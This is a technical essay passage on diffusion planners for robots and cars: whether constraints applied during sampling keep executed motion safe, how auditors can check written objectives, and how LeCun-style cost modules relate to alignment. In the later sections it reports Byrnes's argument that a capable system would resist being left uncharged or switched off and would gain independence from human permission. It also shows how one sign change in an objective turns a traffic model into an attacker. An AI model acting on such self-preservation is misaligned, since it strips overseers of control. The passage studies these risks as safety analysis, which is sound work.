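The indicator $\mathbb I$ gives no useful gradient because it is flat on both sides of the limit. Earlier planners trained a network to predict the cost of a noisy plan and followed its gradient. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such predictions correlated poorly with the true cost on several tasks. Its planner, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), makes the budget an input to the prior, as the Decision Diffuser does with its return label. For training, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compute the total cost of each recorded trajectory and train the network to generate plans that fit a given budget. At sampling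 time, the user enters the budget, and a separate gradient from a learned reward network steers the plan towards high reward.

The reward gradient can undo the effect of the budget. If the recordings with the highest reward also contain the most risky behavior, following the gradient raises the cost too. Chen and colleagues therefore relabel the training data for the reward network. Any trajectory with a cost in its first few steps gets a negative reward large enough to rank it below every trajectory without one there. They focus on these steps because the robot carries them out before it replans, so it can't avoid their costs later. They prove that relabeling reduces the extra cost caused by the reward gradient, assuming that avoiding early costs also lowers the total cost, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a plan stays within its budget.

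In tests on 38 simulated tasks with a cost limit of 10, SDGD kept its average cost within the limit on 36, compared with 27 for the next-best method and 15 for TREBI, an earlier diffusion planner that uses cost gradients. On the other two tasks, SDGD's average cost was 2.7 and 4.6 times the limit. Each average covers 60 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit even on the 36 tasks. SDGD also gave up a lot of reward on some tasks. On one walking task it earned 0.09, while a method that switches between several policies earned 0.80 at a much lower cost.

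Two further experiments support keeping the cost and the reward separate. When Chen and colleagues swapped the roles, using a gradient for the cost and the reward as the input, the planner exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks tested. In a driving simulator, with the budget's influence at its weakest setting, raising the reward scale increased the cost from 0.14 to 1.84 times the limit. At the strongest setting, the same change brought the cost to only 0.21 times the limit. The budget therefore controls the cost only if its influence is strong enough relative to the other guidance settings.

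Users can change the budget without retraining. One trained model handled limits of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks, and it adjusted when the limit rose from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode. But to count a new kind of event as unsafe, users would have to relabel the recordings and retrain the prior, as with the Decision Diffuser's labels, and also retrain the reward network. With SafeDiffuser, they could write a new barrier function instead, as long as the event depends on the states in the plan and has a differentiable formula.

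## Do constraints imposed during sampling hold when the plan is carried out?

SafeDiffuser's theorem is about the states in a plan. The robot that carries out the plan may lag behind, skid or run into something that the rule leaves out. When a paper calls a diffusion planner safe, it may be making any of four claims:

1. Every state in the sampled plan satisfies the safety rule.
2. The robot could physically follow the plan.
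3. The robot's actual motion satisfies the rule.
4. The robot completes its task.

None of these implies any of the others. A plan can avoid every forbidden region by going through a wall. A robot that tries to follow such a plan may get stuck somewhere harmless, moving safely but never reaching the goal. Another robot may reach the goal by driving through a forbidden region. A safe plan ensures safe motion only if the robot can follow it, the controller keeps the robot close enough to it, and the hazards are where the rule assumes they are.

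### Safe plans, unsafe motion

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, object that SafeDiffuser applies the barrier condition along the wrong time index. In ordinary control, the condition limits how fast a car may approach the one ahead. SafeDiffuser instead limits how fast the plan may change between denoising steps, which do not correspond to the vehicle's physical motion. Ku and Lyu conclude that the executed trajectory has no formal safety certificate.

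In *DiRecT*, Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) measured how often safe plans lead to unsafe motion by checking both the plan and the motion in each run. They trained a diffusion model on the large maze from the Diffuser experiments and added forbidden regions only at test time, in the same places as Xiao and colleagues had for SafeDiffuser. They tested two versions, one with broad passages and one with narrow ones. Each method sampled 100 plans between the same two endpoints. A simple controller then steered a ball along each plan for up to 800 time steps, correcting it in proportion to how far its position and speed differed from the plan's. The ball can enter a forbidden region without bouncing off, so a violation doesn't end the run.

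The percentages in the table are the shares of plans and of runs that avoided the forbidden regions. The score measures progress on the task, and unguided Diffuser gets about 1.60. DiRecT is Giaretta and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Safe plans, broad | Safe runs, broad | Score, broad | Safe plans, narrow | Safe runs, narrow | Score, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no rule | 0% | 0% | 1.60 | 0% | 0% | 1.60 |
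| Gradient guidance | 4% | 4% | 1.59 | 0% | 0% | 1.62 |
| Projected diffusion | 100% | 22% | 1.12 | 42% | 78% | 0.16 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust-safe | 100% | 4% | 1.19 | 0% | 0% | 0.74 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed-safe | 100% | 52% | 0.91 | 76% | 37% | 1.16 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 100% | 4% | 1.22 | 0% | 0% | 0.73 |
| DiRecT | 100% | 97% | 1.50 | 100% | 94% | 1.62 |

In the broad maze, every plan from all three SafeDiffuser variants satisfied the safety constraint, as the theorem guarantees. But when the plans were carried out, the ball entered a forbidden region in 96 of 100 runs with two of the variants. With the robust-safe variant, it spent an average of 66 time steps inside, compared with 46 for Diffuser, which had no constraint.

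In the narrow maze, projected diffusion's runs were safer than its plans, and the method ranked second on safety. However, its score was only a tenth of Diffuser's, so most of the safe runs can't have completed the task. The ball probably got stuck before it reached a forbidden region.

Giaretta and colleagues attribute the gap in the broad maze to the rival methods' plans, which they show often went through the maze's walls. The constraint covered only the forbidden regions, not the walls. Jerky plans are a less likely explanation, because projected diffusion's plans were as smooth as DiRecT's by the paper's acceleration measure.

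The walls also show how little a check of physical feasibility may cover. Giaretta and colleagues required each plan to obey a simple model of the ball's motion,

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+c,$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the action, and $A$, $B$ and $c$ are constants fitted to about four million recorded transitions. A single linear formula like this can describe how a push changes the ball's speed, but not that the ball stops at a wall. A plan through a wall can therefore satisfy both the safety rule and the dynamics model. Only the trajectory prior contains information about the walls, because the recorded routes go around them. A correction that pushes the plan off the data loses this information.

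The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Giaretta and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and adapted them, for example by adding the motion model to SafeDiffuser's quadratic program. They report that these extra constraints made some SafeDiffuser variants unstable on certain samples. The robust-safe variant scored 1.19 in their tests and 1.52 in the SafeDiffuser paper, so the adaptation may have hurt it. All 100 runs also used the same endpoints, so DiRecT's 97% is a result for one route, not for mazes in general.

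In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target line while avoiding six pillars. At test time, Giaretta and colleagues enlarged one pillar and closed off two areas at the sides. The planner made a new plan after every four actions.

| Method | Safe runs | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no rule | 6% | 96% |
| Gradient guidance | 88% | 98% |
| Projected diffusion | 77% | 97% |
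| SafeDiffuser, robust-safe | 37% | 82% |
| DiRecT | 100% | 100% |

Diffuser nearly always completed the task but usually broke a rule while doing so. Gradient guidance, a soft penalty that does not guarantee the plan meets the constraints, led to safer motion than two methods that impose hard constraints. A hard constraint on the plan therefore does not ensure safer behavior than a soft one if enforcing it makes the plan harder to follow.

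### Constraining only the finished plan

DiRecT notes that a safety rule applies to the finished plan, while projected diffusion also enforces it on half-denoised tables. Those tables are supposed to be noisy. Forcing them to avoid obstacles and obey the laws of motion removes noise that should be present at that step, so the network has to denoise tables unlike those it was trained on.

Giaretta and colleagues instead treat denoising as a process that a controller can push. Let $u$ be the push added during sampling, $\tau^0$ the finished plan, $S$ the set of plans that satisfy the constraints, and $C$ an optional cost such as path length. The ideal push solves

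$$\min_u\ \mathbb E\Big[\lambda\,C(\tau^0)+\tfrac12\int\|u\|^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tau^0\in S,$$

where the integral adds up the squared push over the whole of denoising and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the cost. The constraint applies only to $\tau^0$, so the table can violate the rule along the way. The squared push has a useful meaning: half its expected total, the second term in the formula, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the pushed sampling process and the unguided one. Minimizing it therefore keeps the sampler as close to the prior as the constraint allows, much as the reweighted distribution does for a soft objective.

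Solving this problem exactly is intractable because each push affects the finished plan through all the remaining runs of the network. DiRecT approximates it by looking one step ahead:

1. Run an ordinary denoising step, including its random noise, to get a tentative table.
2. Use the network to estimate the clean plan $\hat\tau$ that this table will become.
3. Find a plan $\hat\tau^\star$ that satisfies the constraints, stays close to $\hat\tau$ and has a low cost.
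4. Add $a(\hat\tau^\star-\hat\tau)$ to the tentative table, where $a$ is the factor by which noise at this level shrinks a clean plan.

After the last denoising step, DiRecT returns $\hat\tau^\star$ itself.

If the rule requires a coordinate to be at least 1 and the estimated clean value is 0.2, the correction to the clean estimate is 0.8. Early in sampling, when $a$ is 0.1, this moves the noisy entry by 0.08. Late in sampling, when $a$ is 0.9, it moves the entry by 0.72. If the noisy table were projected directly, the correction would depend on the noise instead. An entry at −0.7 would jump to 1 and an entry at 1.3 would not move, even if the estimated clean value was 0.2 in both cases.

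The maze test compares the two approaches fairly directly, because DiRecT and projected diffusion both used 32 denoising steps, corrected the second half of them, and ran the same optimization program with the same motion model. In the broad maze, 97% of DiRecT's runs were safe, compared with 22% for projected diffusion, though DiRecT's preference for short paths may also have helped. The relaxed-safe version of SafeDiffuser, which lets states cross obstacles early in sampling, also did much better than the other two SafeDiffuser variants, which fits the argument against enforcing the constraint too soon.

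DiRecT formally guarantees only that the returned plan satisfies the constraints if the optimizer finds a plan that does so at the last step. This follows directly from returning the optimizer's answer, and it doesn't extend to the ball's motion. All of DiRecT's plans in the maze were safe, but 3 of 100 runs in the broad version and 6 of 100 in the narrow one were unsafe. These failures must have arisen after planning, when the ball departed from its plan. Giaretta and colleagues attribute such departures to the mismatch between the learned motion model and the environment. They found that carrying out the planned actions without a controller to correct the ball's course was impractical over the whole route.

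With the extra optimization, a plan took 18 seconds in the broad maze and 98 seconds in the narrow one, compared with about 0.3 seconds for Diffuser. The arm's shorter plans took 0.7 seconds each.

### Enforcing the barrier in plan time

PC-Diffuser applies the barrier condition to a simulated drive along the plan. It builds on DiffusionPlanner, a diffusion model that generates a car's path together with predicted paths for the surrounding traffic. At each denoising step, PC-Diffuser does the following:

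1. Estimate the clean plan from the noisy table.
2. Select the vehicles that come close to the car in the predicted paths, and keep them selected for the rest of sampling.
3. Simulate a car following the planned path, and slow it down wherever the barrier condition requires.
4. Replace the clean estimate with the simulated drive, add noise to it again and continue denoising.

The simulation uses the kinematic bicycle model, a standard simplification that treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. The model's state consists of position, heading, steering angle and speed. A tracking controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow the planned positions, so the model car can drive the resulting path.

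The barrier function $b$ is the distance between two vehicles minus a safety margin. Ku and Lyu represent each vehicle by a line from its rear to its front and subtract the vehicles' half-widths, which leaves more usable room in narrow lanes than a circle around each vehicle's center would. The correction leaves the steering as planned and changes only the speed $v$. With a fixed gain $\rho$, the condition is

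$$k\,v\ge-\rho\,b,$$

where $k$ is the change in $b$ for each meter that the car drives. If the car is heading straight for a parked vehicle, $k$ is $-1$.

Ku and Lyu prove that some permitted speed always exists as long as $b$ isn't negative, because a speed of zero satisfies the condition. But the formula for $k$ includes only the car's own motion, so a stationary car satisfies the condition even while an oncoming truck approaches it. The speed program also has no limit on braking. Suppose the gain is 0.5 per second and a vehicle suddenly appears straight ahead, 4 meters beyond the margin, while the car is moving at 10 meters per second. The condition then limits the car to 2 meters per second at the next time step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the car would have to brake at 80 meters per second squared, roughly ten times what a car can do on a dry road. The implementation also includes slack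 variables, which let the program violate the condition when it can't be met.

Ku and Lyu tested the method on the 68 scenarios in a standard set of nuPlan driving simulations where DiffusionPlanner had collided, about 7% of the set. They added each safety method to the same planner. MPC-CBF, a competing method, optimizes several steps of driving at once under barrier conditions and a vehicle model, but it can change the steering. The nuPlan score combines safety, progress and comfort into a number from 0 to 1.

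| Method | Collision rate | nuPlan score |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionPlanner alone | 100% | 0.00 |
| Gradient guidance | 74.3% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust-safe | 81.4% | 0.10 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed-safe | 78.6% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 88.6% | 0.07 |
| MPC-CBF | 79.3% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser without the vehicle model | 21.3% | 0.30 |
| PC-Diffuser, corrected only at the last step | 16.9% | 0.47 |
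| PC-Diffuser, all vehicles included | 11.8% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.3% | 0.59 |

The vehicle model explains only part of the large reduction in collisions. Without the model, PC-Diffuser still collided far less often than any other method compared, while MPC-CBF had a vehicle model and collided in 79% of cases. Keeping to the planned path and slowing down was probably more important. In one left turn across traffic, MPC-CBF produced a drivable plan that swerved into the oncoming lane, and SafeDiffuser produced a plan that no car could drive. PC-Diffuser waited for the oncoming cars and then turned.

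These figures come from scenarios selected because the original planner failed in them, so they can't show whether a safety method causes new collisions elsewhere. On two full test sets, PC-Diffuser raised the scores from 0.83 to 0.88 and from 0.69 to 0.78, which is reassuring on this point. In the table, PC-Diffuser's 10.3% corresponds to 7 of 68 scenarios, but the competing methods' percentages fit a set of 70. This unexplained difference is too small to affect the ranking.

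Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated drivers who sometimes swarm the car from all sides, which would make a crash unavoidable. Real drivers may behave better, but the guarantee still depends on what other vehicles do. Planning speed is another limit, because correcting every denoising step takes five times as long as running the original planner and allows only two plans per second. A car driving at 15 meters per second covers 7.5 meters between plans.

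### Collisions between the time steps

Even a perfectly executed plan can violate a constraint between the states it lists. If a car drives at 10 meters per second and its plan has one state every 0.1 seconds, the listed positions are a meter apart. The car's path could pass through a 30-centimeter-wide bollard between two of those positions, even though every state in the plan satisfies the constraint.

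Amiri, Didari and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence*, give an example with two robots among several obstacles, where checking the paths at eight moments misses collisions between those moments. Their planner, GlobMP, represents a path as a polynomial in time. The squared distance to the center of a round obstacle, minus the square of its radius, is then also a polynomial, and GlobMP tests whether it is non-negative over the whole time interval. GlobMP can plan a path from scratch or correct a learned planner's path while staying within a set distance of it.

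Amiri and colleagues also tested DiRecT and other planners on teams of robots that have to avoid each other, and the results show how much the condition in DiRecT's guarantee matters. On a map called Highways with 12 robots and the lowest speed limit, all of DiRecT's sampled plans satisfied the constraints, compared with 29% for a simpler method that samples without constraints and projects only the finished plan. Both methods end by trying to find a permitted plan, but DiRecT also moves towards one throughout sampling, which leaves less for the final optimization to correct.

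DiRecT did much worse on two other maps, Conveyor and Cross-Room. At the medium speed limit, with nine or more robots, DiRecT and the other methods compared with GlobMP each solved at most 10% of the instances, even with 64 attempts at each. GlobMP solved at least 70% of the Conveyor instances with a single attempt, and all the Cross-Room instances with up to 15 robots. Giaretta and colleagues had reported much better results for DiRecT in their own multi-robot tests, including on a map called Conveyor. Each group ran the other methods itself, so differences in maps and settings may explain the disagreement. DiRecT did better than GlobMP on Highways at the lowest speed limit, where it solved all the instances with 12 and 18 robots, while GlobMP solved 60% of those with 12 and none with 18.

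Amiri and colleagues then ran plans for 12 robots on real hardware, once per method and map, with obstacles that existed only in software. Robots following DiRecT's plans stayed clear of the obstacles on two maps, but five of the 12 entered an obstacle on Conveyor and six did on Cross-Room. DiRecT rarely found a valid plan on those last two maps, so these entries should not count as tracking failures. GlobMP's robots stayed clear on all four maps with obstacles.

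### What the guarantees take for granted

Each guarantee holds only if certain other things are true. The table gives the main ones.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What has to be true for the motion to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | Every state in the finished plan | The robot can follow the plan and stays close to it |
| DiRecT | Every constraint on the finished plan | The optimizer succeeds and the motion model is accurate |
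| PC-Diffuser | A simulated drive among the selected vehicles | The car behaves like the bicycle model and the predictions are right |
| GlobMP | Every instant of a planned curve | The robot can follow the curve |

All four methods also need to know where the hazards are. In the maze experiments, the researchers supplied the forbidden regions as exact formulas, so no detection was needed. If a map placed a region half a meter to the left of the real hazard, the planner would reliably avoid the mapped region but could still enter the hazard.

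PC-Diffuser takes vehicle positions from nuPlan's labeled recordings and simulated traffic, so its tests don't cover cases where a camera fails to detect a cyclist. Its barrier function is a short, readable formula, but some of the inputs come from a neural network, the diffusion model that forecasts the other vehicles' paths. A vehicle that stays far away in the forecast is never selected for the barrier condition, so if it then changes lanes unexpectedly, the plan contains no constraint to avoid it.

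Amiri and colleagues separate choosing constraints from enforcing them. In their experiments with a two-armed humanoid robot, a vision-language model selects constraints based on the scene, such as an area to keep out of or how firmly to grip. GlobMP then corrects the motions proposed by a learned policy so that they satisfy those constraints. If the vision-language model selects the wrong constraints, GlobMP still enforces them, for example by keeping the robot out of the wrong area. For constraints on the hands' positions, GlobMP's guarantee that the motion satisfies the constraints is only approximate, because it uses a linear approximation of how the joints move the hands.

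The humanoid's learned policies failed mostly because they met observations unlike their training data. Amiri and colleagues acknowledge that no constraint on motion can detect this. Success rates with corrected motions were still equal or higher on all four tasks, with nine or ten trials per task for each version of the system.

### Can a lower-level controller close the gap?

Defenders of sampling constraints can reply that a fast controller sits between the planner and the motors and corrects the robot's course many times a second, so the plan doesn't have to predict the motion exactly. If the controller keeps the robot within 10 centimeters of the plan, a plan that stays at least 10 centimeters outside every hazard is enough for safety.

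This argument is sound, but it requires a known limit on the tracking error and a margin at least that large. The margins in the earlier experiments were small. SafeDiffuser's worst value for the elliptical obstacle was 0.010. By the formula used there, the closest planned state was outside the obstacle's edge by about 0.5% of the obstacle's radius, or 5 millimeters for a radius of 1 meter.

The maze results support the reply only for plans that the robot can follow. In the broad maze, the same type of controller tracked every method's plans, and 97% of runs were safe with DiRecT, compared with 4% with robust-safe SafeDiffuser. The controller can correct small deviations from the plan, but it can't move the ball through a wall. It also has no information about the forbidden regions, so once the ball is far from its plan, the controller pulls it straight back, even if that path crosses a forbidden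 region.

A stronger form of the reply adds a safety filter that checks each command against the robot's measured state, as in Ames and colleagues' cruise control. Such filters act in real time and work even when the plan is bad. But Ku and Lyu point out that they consider only the present moment and can disrupt a sensible longer plan. Ku and Lyu have a similar concern about systems that switch from a learned plan to a backup when they predict a collision. The backup is often emergency braking, which can be dangerous in dense traffic.

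Building the rule into sampling can make these interventions rarer. When Ku and Lyu corrected the plan at every denoising step, the program needed its slack variables less often as sampling went on. A single correction at the end needed them more often and led to more collisions. The planner and the filter therefore work better together than alone.

But if the filter is what makes the motion safe, anyone who adds a forbidden region to the sampler has to add it to the filter too. Otherwise, the filter could steer the robot away from a hazard it already covers and into the new region.

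## What can an auditor check when the objective is written out?

When a diffusion planner's objective is written out, an auditor who did not build the planner can read the formula as well as watch what the planner does. With most learned controllers, the auditor can only watch, because training has mixed the reward into the weights.

An auditor can use the formula to draw conclusions about every possible plan, including ones nobody has thought to test. For example, if it has no term for the robot's elbow, two plans that differ only in the elbow's path get the same score. The weights show how much of one quantity the objective trades for another. An auditor can also write a few plans by hand and score them without running the robot or the prior, then score them again after the objective changes to see which ones score higher or lower.

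### A published formula

The contact formula in Diffuser's block stacking is a good first case, because Janner and colleagues print it in full. It covers the contact between the robot arm and the block it has to move:

$$-\sum_{t=0}^{64}(c_t-1)^2.$$

A careful reader will notice several things without running any code:

- The text describes the term as covering the first 64 time steps, but a sum from 0 to 64 has 65 terms. The difference is harmless here, but in a safety rule it could decide whether the last moment counts.
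- The paper presents the formula as $h$, the function that multiplies the prior's probability. It can't be $h$, because it is never positive and a probability can't be negative. It has to be the logarithm of $h$.
- Block-stacking plans have 128 steps, so the second half of the plan can contain any amount of contact or none.
- The formula penalizes every step before the arm reaches the block, including the steps it needs to get there.
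- $c_t$ is an entry in the plan. It is a number that the diffusion model generates, and no sensor has measured it.

The gradient of the formula with respect to $c_t$ is $2(1-c_t)$, and its gradient with respect to every other entry is zero. Guidance therefore directly changes only the row of the table that records contact. The prior has learned which arm positions go with contact, so in later denoising steps it adjusts the rest of the plan to match, and the arm moves towards the block. An auditor can read the formula, but the resulting movement also depends on what the neural network has learned.

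### A worked audit

Suppose an engineer keeps this contact term and adds two others, one for the distance between the block and its target and one for a glass vase on the table:

$$\mathcal J=-\|b_{127}-g\|^2-\sum_{t=0}^{64}(c_t-1)^2-\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{127}\max(0,\;0.2-\|q_t-o\|)^2.$$

Here $b_{127}$ is the block's final position, $g$ is its target, $q_t$ is the position of the gripper and $o$ is the center of the vase, all in meters. The last term penalizes the gripper for coming within 20 centimeters of the vase's center. The engineer has set $\lambda=10$.

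The auditor writes five plans by hand and scores them. In the second plan, the gripper passes straight over the vase's position at 5 centimeters per step, so it spends seven steps inside the 20-centimeter zone. The squared depths add up to 0.11, which gives a penalty of 1.1.

| Hand-made plan | Distance term | Contact term | Vase term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes around the vase, touches the block from step 30 | 0 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
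| Goes through the vase, touches the block from step 20 | 0 | −20 | −1.1 | −21.1 |
| Same as the first, but the elbow hits a person | 0 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| Same as the first, but the block ends 50 cm off target | −0.25 | −30 | 0 | −30.25 |
| Arm never moves, contact row filled with ones, block stays 50 cm off target | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The table shows four faults. Breaking the vase adds a penalty of 1.1, while going around it delays contact by ten steps and adds 10, so breaking it scores better. Hitting a person adds no penalty. Leaving the block half a meter from its target adds a quarter of the penalty for touching it one step late, because the engineer measured distance in meters and squared it. The plan with the best score is one in which nothing happens except that the contact row contains false entries, and only the prior makes such a plan unlikely.

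The auditor can also work out how to correct the vase weight, $\lambda$. For the first plan to beat the second, $0.11\lambda$ has to exceed 10, so $\lambda$ has to be above about 91. If the engineer raises it to 200, the auditor can see the entire effect on the test plans: the second plan's total falls to −42 and the other four totals stay the same.

An auditor can also use the formula to establish limits that no number of test plans could. With the original weight of 10, the vase penalty is at most 51.2, even if the gripper stays at the vase's center for all 128 steps. The penalty for never touching the block is 65, so it outweighs the vase penalty however the arm moves.

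An auditor who reads only the formula would still miss some hazards, because the formula covers only what the engineer thought of. The auditor can easily see that it has no term for the elbow, but has to know that elbows can hit people to see why that matters. Someone other than the engineer has to list what can go wrong.

### The same formula in different systems

After the correction, the safe plan scores 12 points higher than the plan that breaks the vase. How likely the planner is to choose the safe plan also depends on the guidance scale and the prior. Suppose these are the only two plans, the sampler is exact, and the prior makes the plan that breaks the vase nine times as likely as the safe one because the table was empty in the recordings.

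| Guidance scale | Effective difference in score | Chance of going through the vase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 73% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 90% |

The formula is the same in all three rows. Janner and colleagues used the two lower scales. The right scale also depends on the length of the plan. Janner and colleagues found that they could shorten plans on many tasks, but only if they also lowered the scale, for example to 0.001 for four-step plans in a running task. A developer who shortens plans to save time may therefore change the strength of a safety term without editing it.

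The auditor needs the prior's weights and training recordings for the same reason. If the prior gave the two plans equal odds, the chance of going through the vase at a scale of 0.1 would be 23% instead of 73%. The auditor also needs the sampler, because guidance is only approximate and some planners use a second formula to choose the final plan.

The formula takes the vase's position $o$ as an input, which may come from a camera, a map or a person typing in coordinates. An auditor has to check the sources of the formula's inputs as well as the formula.

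Finally, the auditor needs a log of the objective in force, because the objective can change from one action to the next. When a language model writes the reward code, as in Yang and colleagues' driving experiments, last month's code would not explain today's maneuver. For every plan, the log should record the exact program, the scale, the inputs, the version of the prior and the separate value of each term. In the original vase example, the −1.1 for the vase would show that the gripper had entered the forbidden zone, even though the total of −21.1 looks like an improvement.

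### Setting the target of a search

Before these planners' safety claims, Wentworth (2022) proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that advanced AI systems in general could be made safer through a separate, replaceable target. He divides the problem of making an AI system do what people want into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing the right target, and inner alignment means getting the system to pursue that target rather than another it picked up in training.

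Wentworth makes two assumptions. A capable system will develop an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends. It will also develop a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to reach whatever target it receives. If both are true, people with good enough tools for reading a network's internals could do the following:

1. Find the concept that corresponds to the target they want.
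2. Find the search process.
3. Connect the search directly to that concept.

Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because people would set the internal target themselves. He says it leaves outer alignment unsolved. He also doesn't think it is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

A diffusion planner already has part of what Wentworth hopes to find: a place for the target, built in by design, so no one has to search the network for it. The remaining difficulty is his first step, which he compares to writing the target in the system's own language of concepts. Diffuser's language consists of the rows in its table. Contact has a row, so it can be written as a formula, but there is no row for "what the user intends", and even "block A is on block B" required a trained classifier.

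A critic commenting on Wentworth's post questions whether the target matters as much as Wentworth assumes. The critic argues that a system can't consider every possible plan, so if it picks the best of ten plans, or even a million, "most of the action is in which plans were generated in the first place", and changing the target wouldn't affect that. Another commenter points to Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized shortcuts for judging who is winning. Someone could change its target to keeping as many pawns as possible, but the shortcuts and stored endgame solutions would no longer help.

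Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, a search program can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough guide to any destination. He also points out that people take on quite arbitrary jobs and work out how to do them, so a retargetable search is possible.

The diffusion experiments partly support each side. Diffuser's maze prior is like Wentworth's straight-line distance, since it worked for new destinations as well as the old one. Its block-stacking prior is closer to Stockfish, because it builds towers even without an objective. The recordings determine which of the two a planner resembles, and an auditor can't tell which from the formula.

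### Fixed costs and a learned critic

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a system in which the objective is a separate module from the start. The system plans in a loop much like Diffuser's. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores them. The actor then uses the gradient of the cost to improve the sequence, carries out the first action or the first few, and plans again.

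The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is a fixed function that measures how bad a state is at that moment. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the system and violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints as examples. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic costs. In diffusion planning, the intrinsic cost could correspond to a written objective, and the critic corresponds to a learned value network.

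LeCun still favors this kind of design. According to Digital Watch's summary of a later talk, *Steering the future of AI*, he expects future systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails. He considers such systems safe by construction and compares the task to making airplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he describes an intelligent machine as one component that searches for solutions and another that checks whether a proposed solution is good. He also says people will remain the "boss" of AI systems that solve individual problems better than they do, because people will tell the systems what to work on. The conversation does not explain how to write a guardrail.

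*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) addresses the missing explanation. Byrnes accepts that LeCun's design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone finds the right intrinsic cost. He argues that nobody knows how to write it.

Some of the cost functions LeCun suggests are easy to write, such as a battery check for hunger. Byrnes argues that a capable system with this cost function would have a reason to prevent people from leaving it uncharged. It might persuade them to recharge it, or find a way to no longer need their permission. Removing the hunger cost wouldn't be enough, since a system with the goal of designing a better solar cell also has reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources. An auditor could understand every line of the battery check without foreseeing any of this.

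How much this worry applies to a planner depends on the plans it can generate. A prior trained on block stacking contains no plans for persuading people, and Yang and colleagues' driving planner looks only eight seconds ahead. With plans this limited, an auditor might be able to list the ways to score well. This becomes harder as the prior covers more kinds of behavior and the plans get longer, but those same changes make a planner more useful.

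Other costs on LeCun's list, such as one that makes the system feel good when people nearby are happy, have no obvious formula. In Byrnes's attempt to fill in the details, people would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone in the picture is in pain, and a network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings. Engineers would then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. This would satisfy LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost be fixed, but nobody could read the network to find out what the objective is.

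Byrnes then identifies two places where learning can go wrong. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike the ones people rated, and the critic has to predict costs for plans unlike any the system has tried. The planner searches for high scores, so it tends to find the situations that these networks score wrongly. Even a perfectly written intrinsic cost would not fix the problem with the critic.

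Byrnes anticipates the defense that LeCun's paper is a broad sketch and that every part of it needs more work. He thinks the motives of a powerful new kind of agent are too important to treat as one more detail, and that researchers should settle them before continuing with the rest.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* offers a more constructive reply. It proposes an extra module, the Altruism Controller, which would track how much of a plan's cost comes from caring about people and how much from things like power and resources. If a plan depended on the second kind much more than is usual in its context, the controller would make the system reconsider. The post concedes that this is not a guarantee, because the controller could fail or the system could tamper with it. It also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether plans meet the standards of disciplines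 such as ethics and physics. A commenter answered that they wouldn't know what code to write for this, even if only one person's opinion counted.

The controller's basic idea works well for written objectives, whose terms are already separate. A program can record how much each term contributes and alert a person when, say, the contact term outweighs the vase term by more than usual, but it can't determine whether the terms are the right ones.

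### Who controls the objective?

People who can correct a planner by replacing its objective can also misuse it that way, and the change can be small. For example, someone testing a self-driving car may want to simulate both ordinary drivers and drivers who try to hit it, because hostile drivers expose weaknesses that would rarely appear in normal traffic. A diffusion model of traffic could produce both kinds of driver. Suppose its prior gives a collision course a probability of 1 in 10,000, the sampler is exact, and the tester adds a single term to the score of any plan that ends in a collision.

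| Score added for a collision | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0000005% |
| 0 | 0.01% |
| +5 | 1.5% |
| +10 | 69% |
| +15 | 99.7% |

Changing a minus sign to a plus sign in the objective turns careful drivers into attackers. The prior keeps the driving realistic in both cases. This is useful in a simulator, but in a real car, anyone with access to the objective could make the same change without training data, a large computer or any knowledge of neural networks.

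The rarity of collisions in the recordings gives little protection. Even if collision courses were a thousand times rarer, 7 more points of reward would make up for it. In Yang and colleagues' planner, only the reward function keeps the car away from others, so a hostile reward function would leave no protection.

A written objective makes this kind of tampering easy to spot if the auditor sees the program that is actually running, because a collision term would have a visible plus sign in front of it. But an attacker could leave the formula alone and change the hazard map or lower the guidance scale. In the vase example, lowering the scale would make the arm go through the vase 90% of the time again. Access controls and logs therefore have to cover the formula and everything else that affects the objective's influence.

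LeCun's solution, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, is to make the intrinsic cost "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", so that the system doesn't drift towards bad behavior. This would rule out objective swaps, which are supposed to make diffusion planners easy to correct. It would also make mistakes permanent. If the engineer in the vase example had locked in a weight of 10, nobody could have raised it to 200.

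LeCun's design is a little less rigid than that passage suggests, because another module, the configurator, can modulate the intrinsic cost to produce different behavior at different times. So an auditor would have to check the configurator's settings as well as the fixed function.

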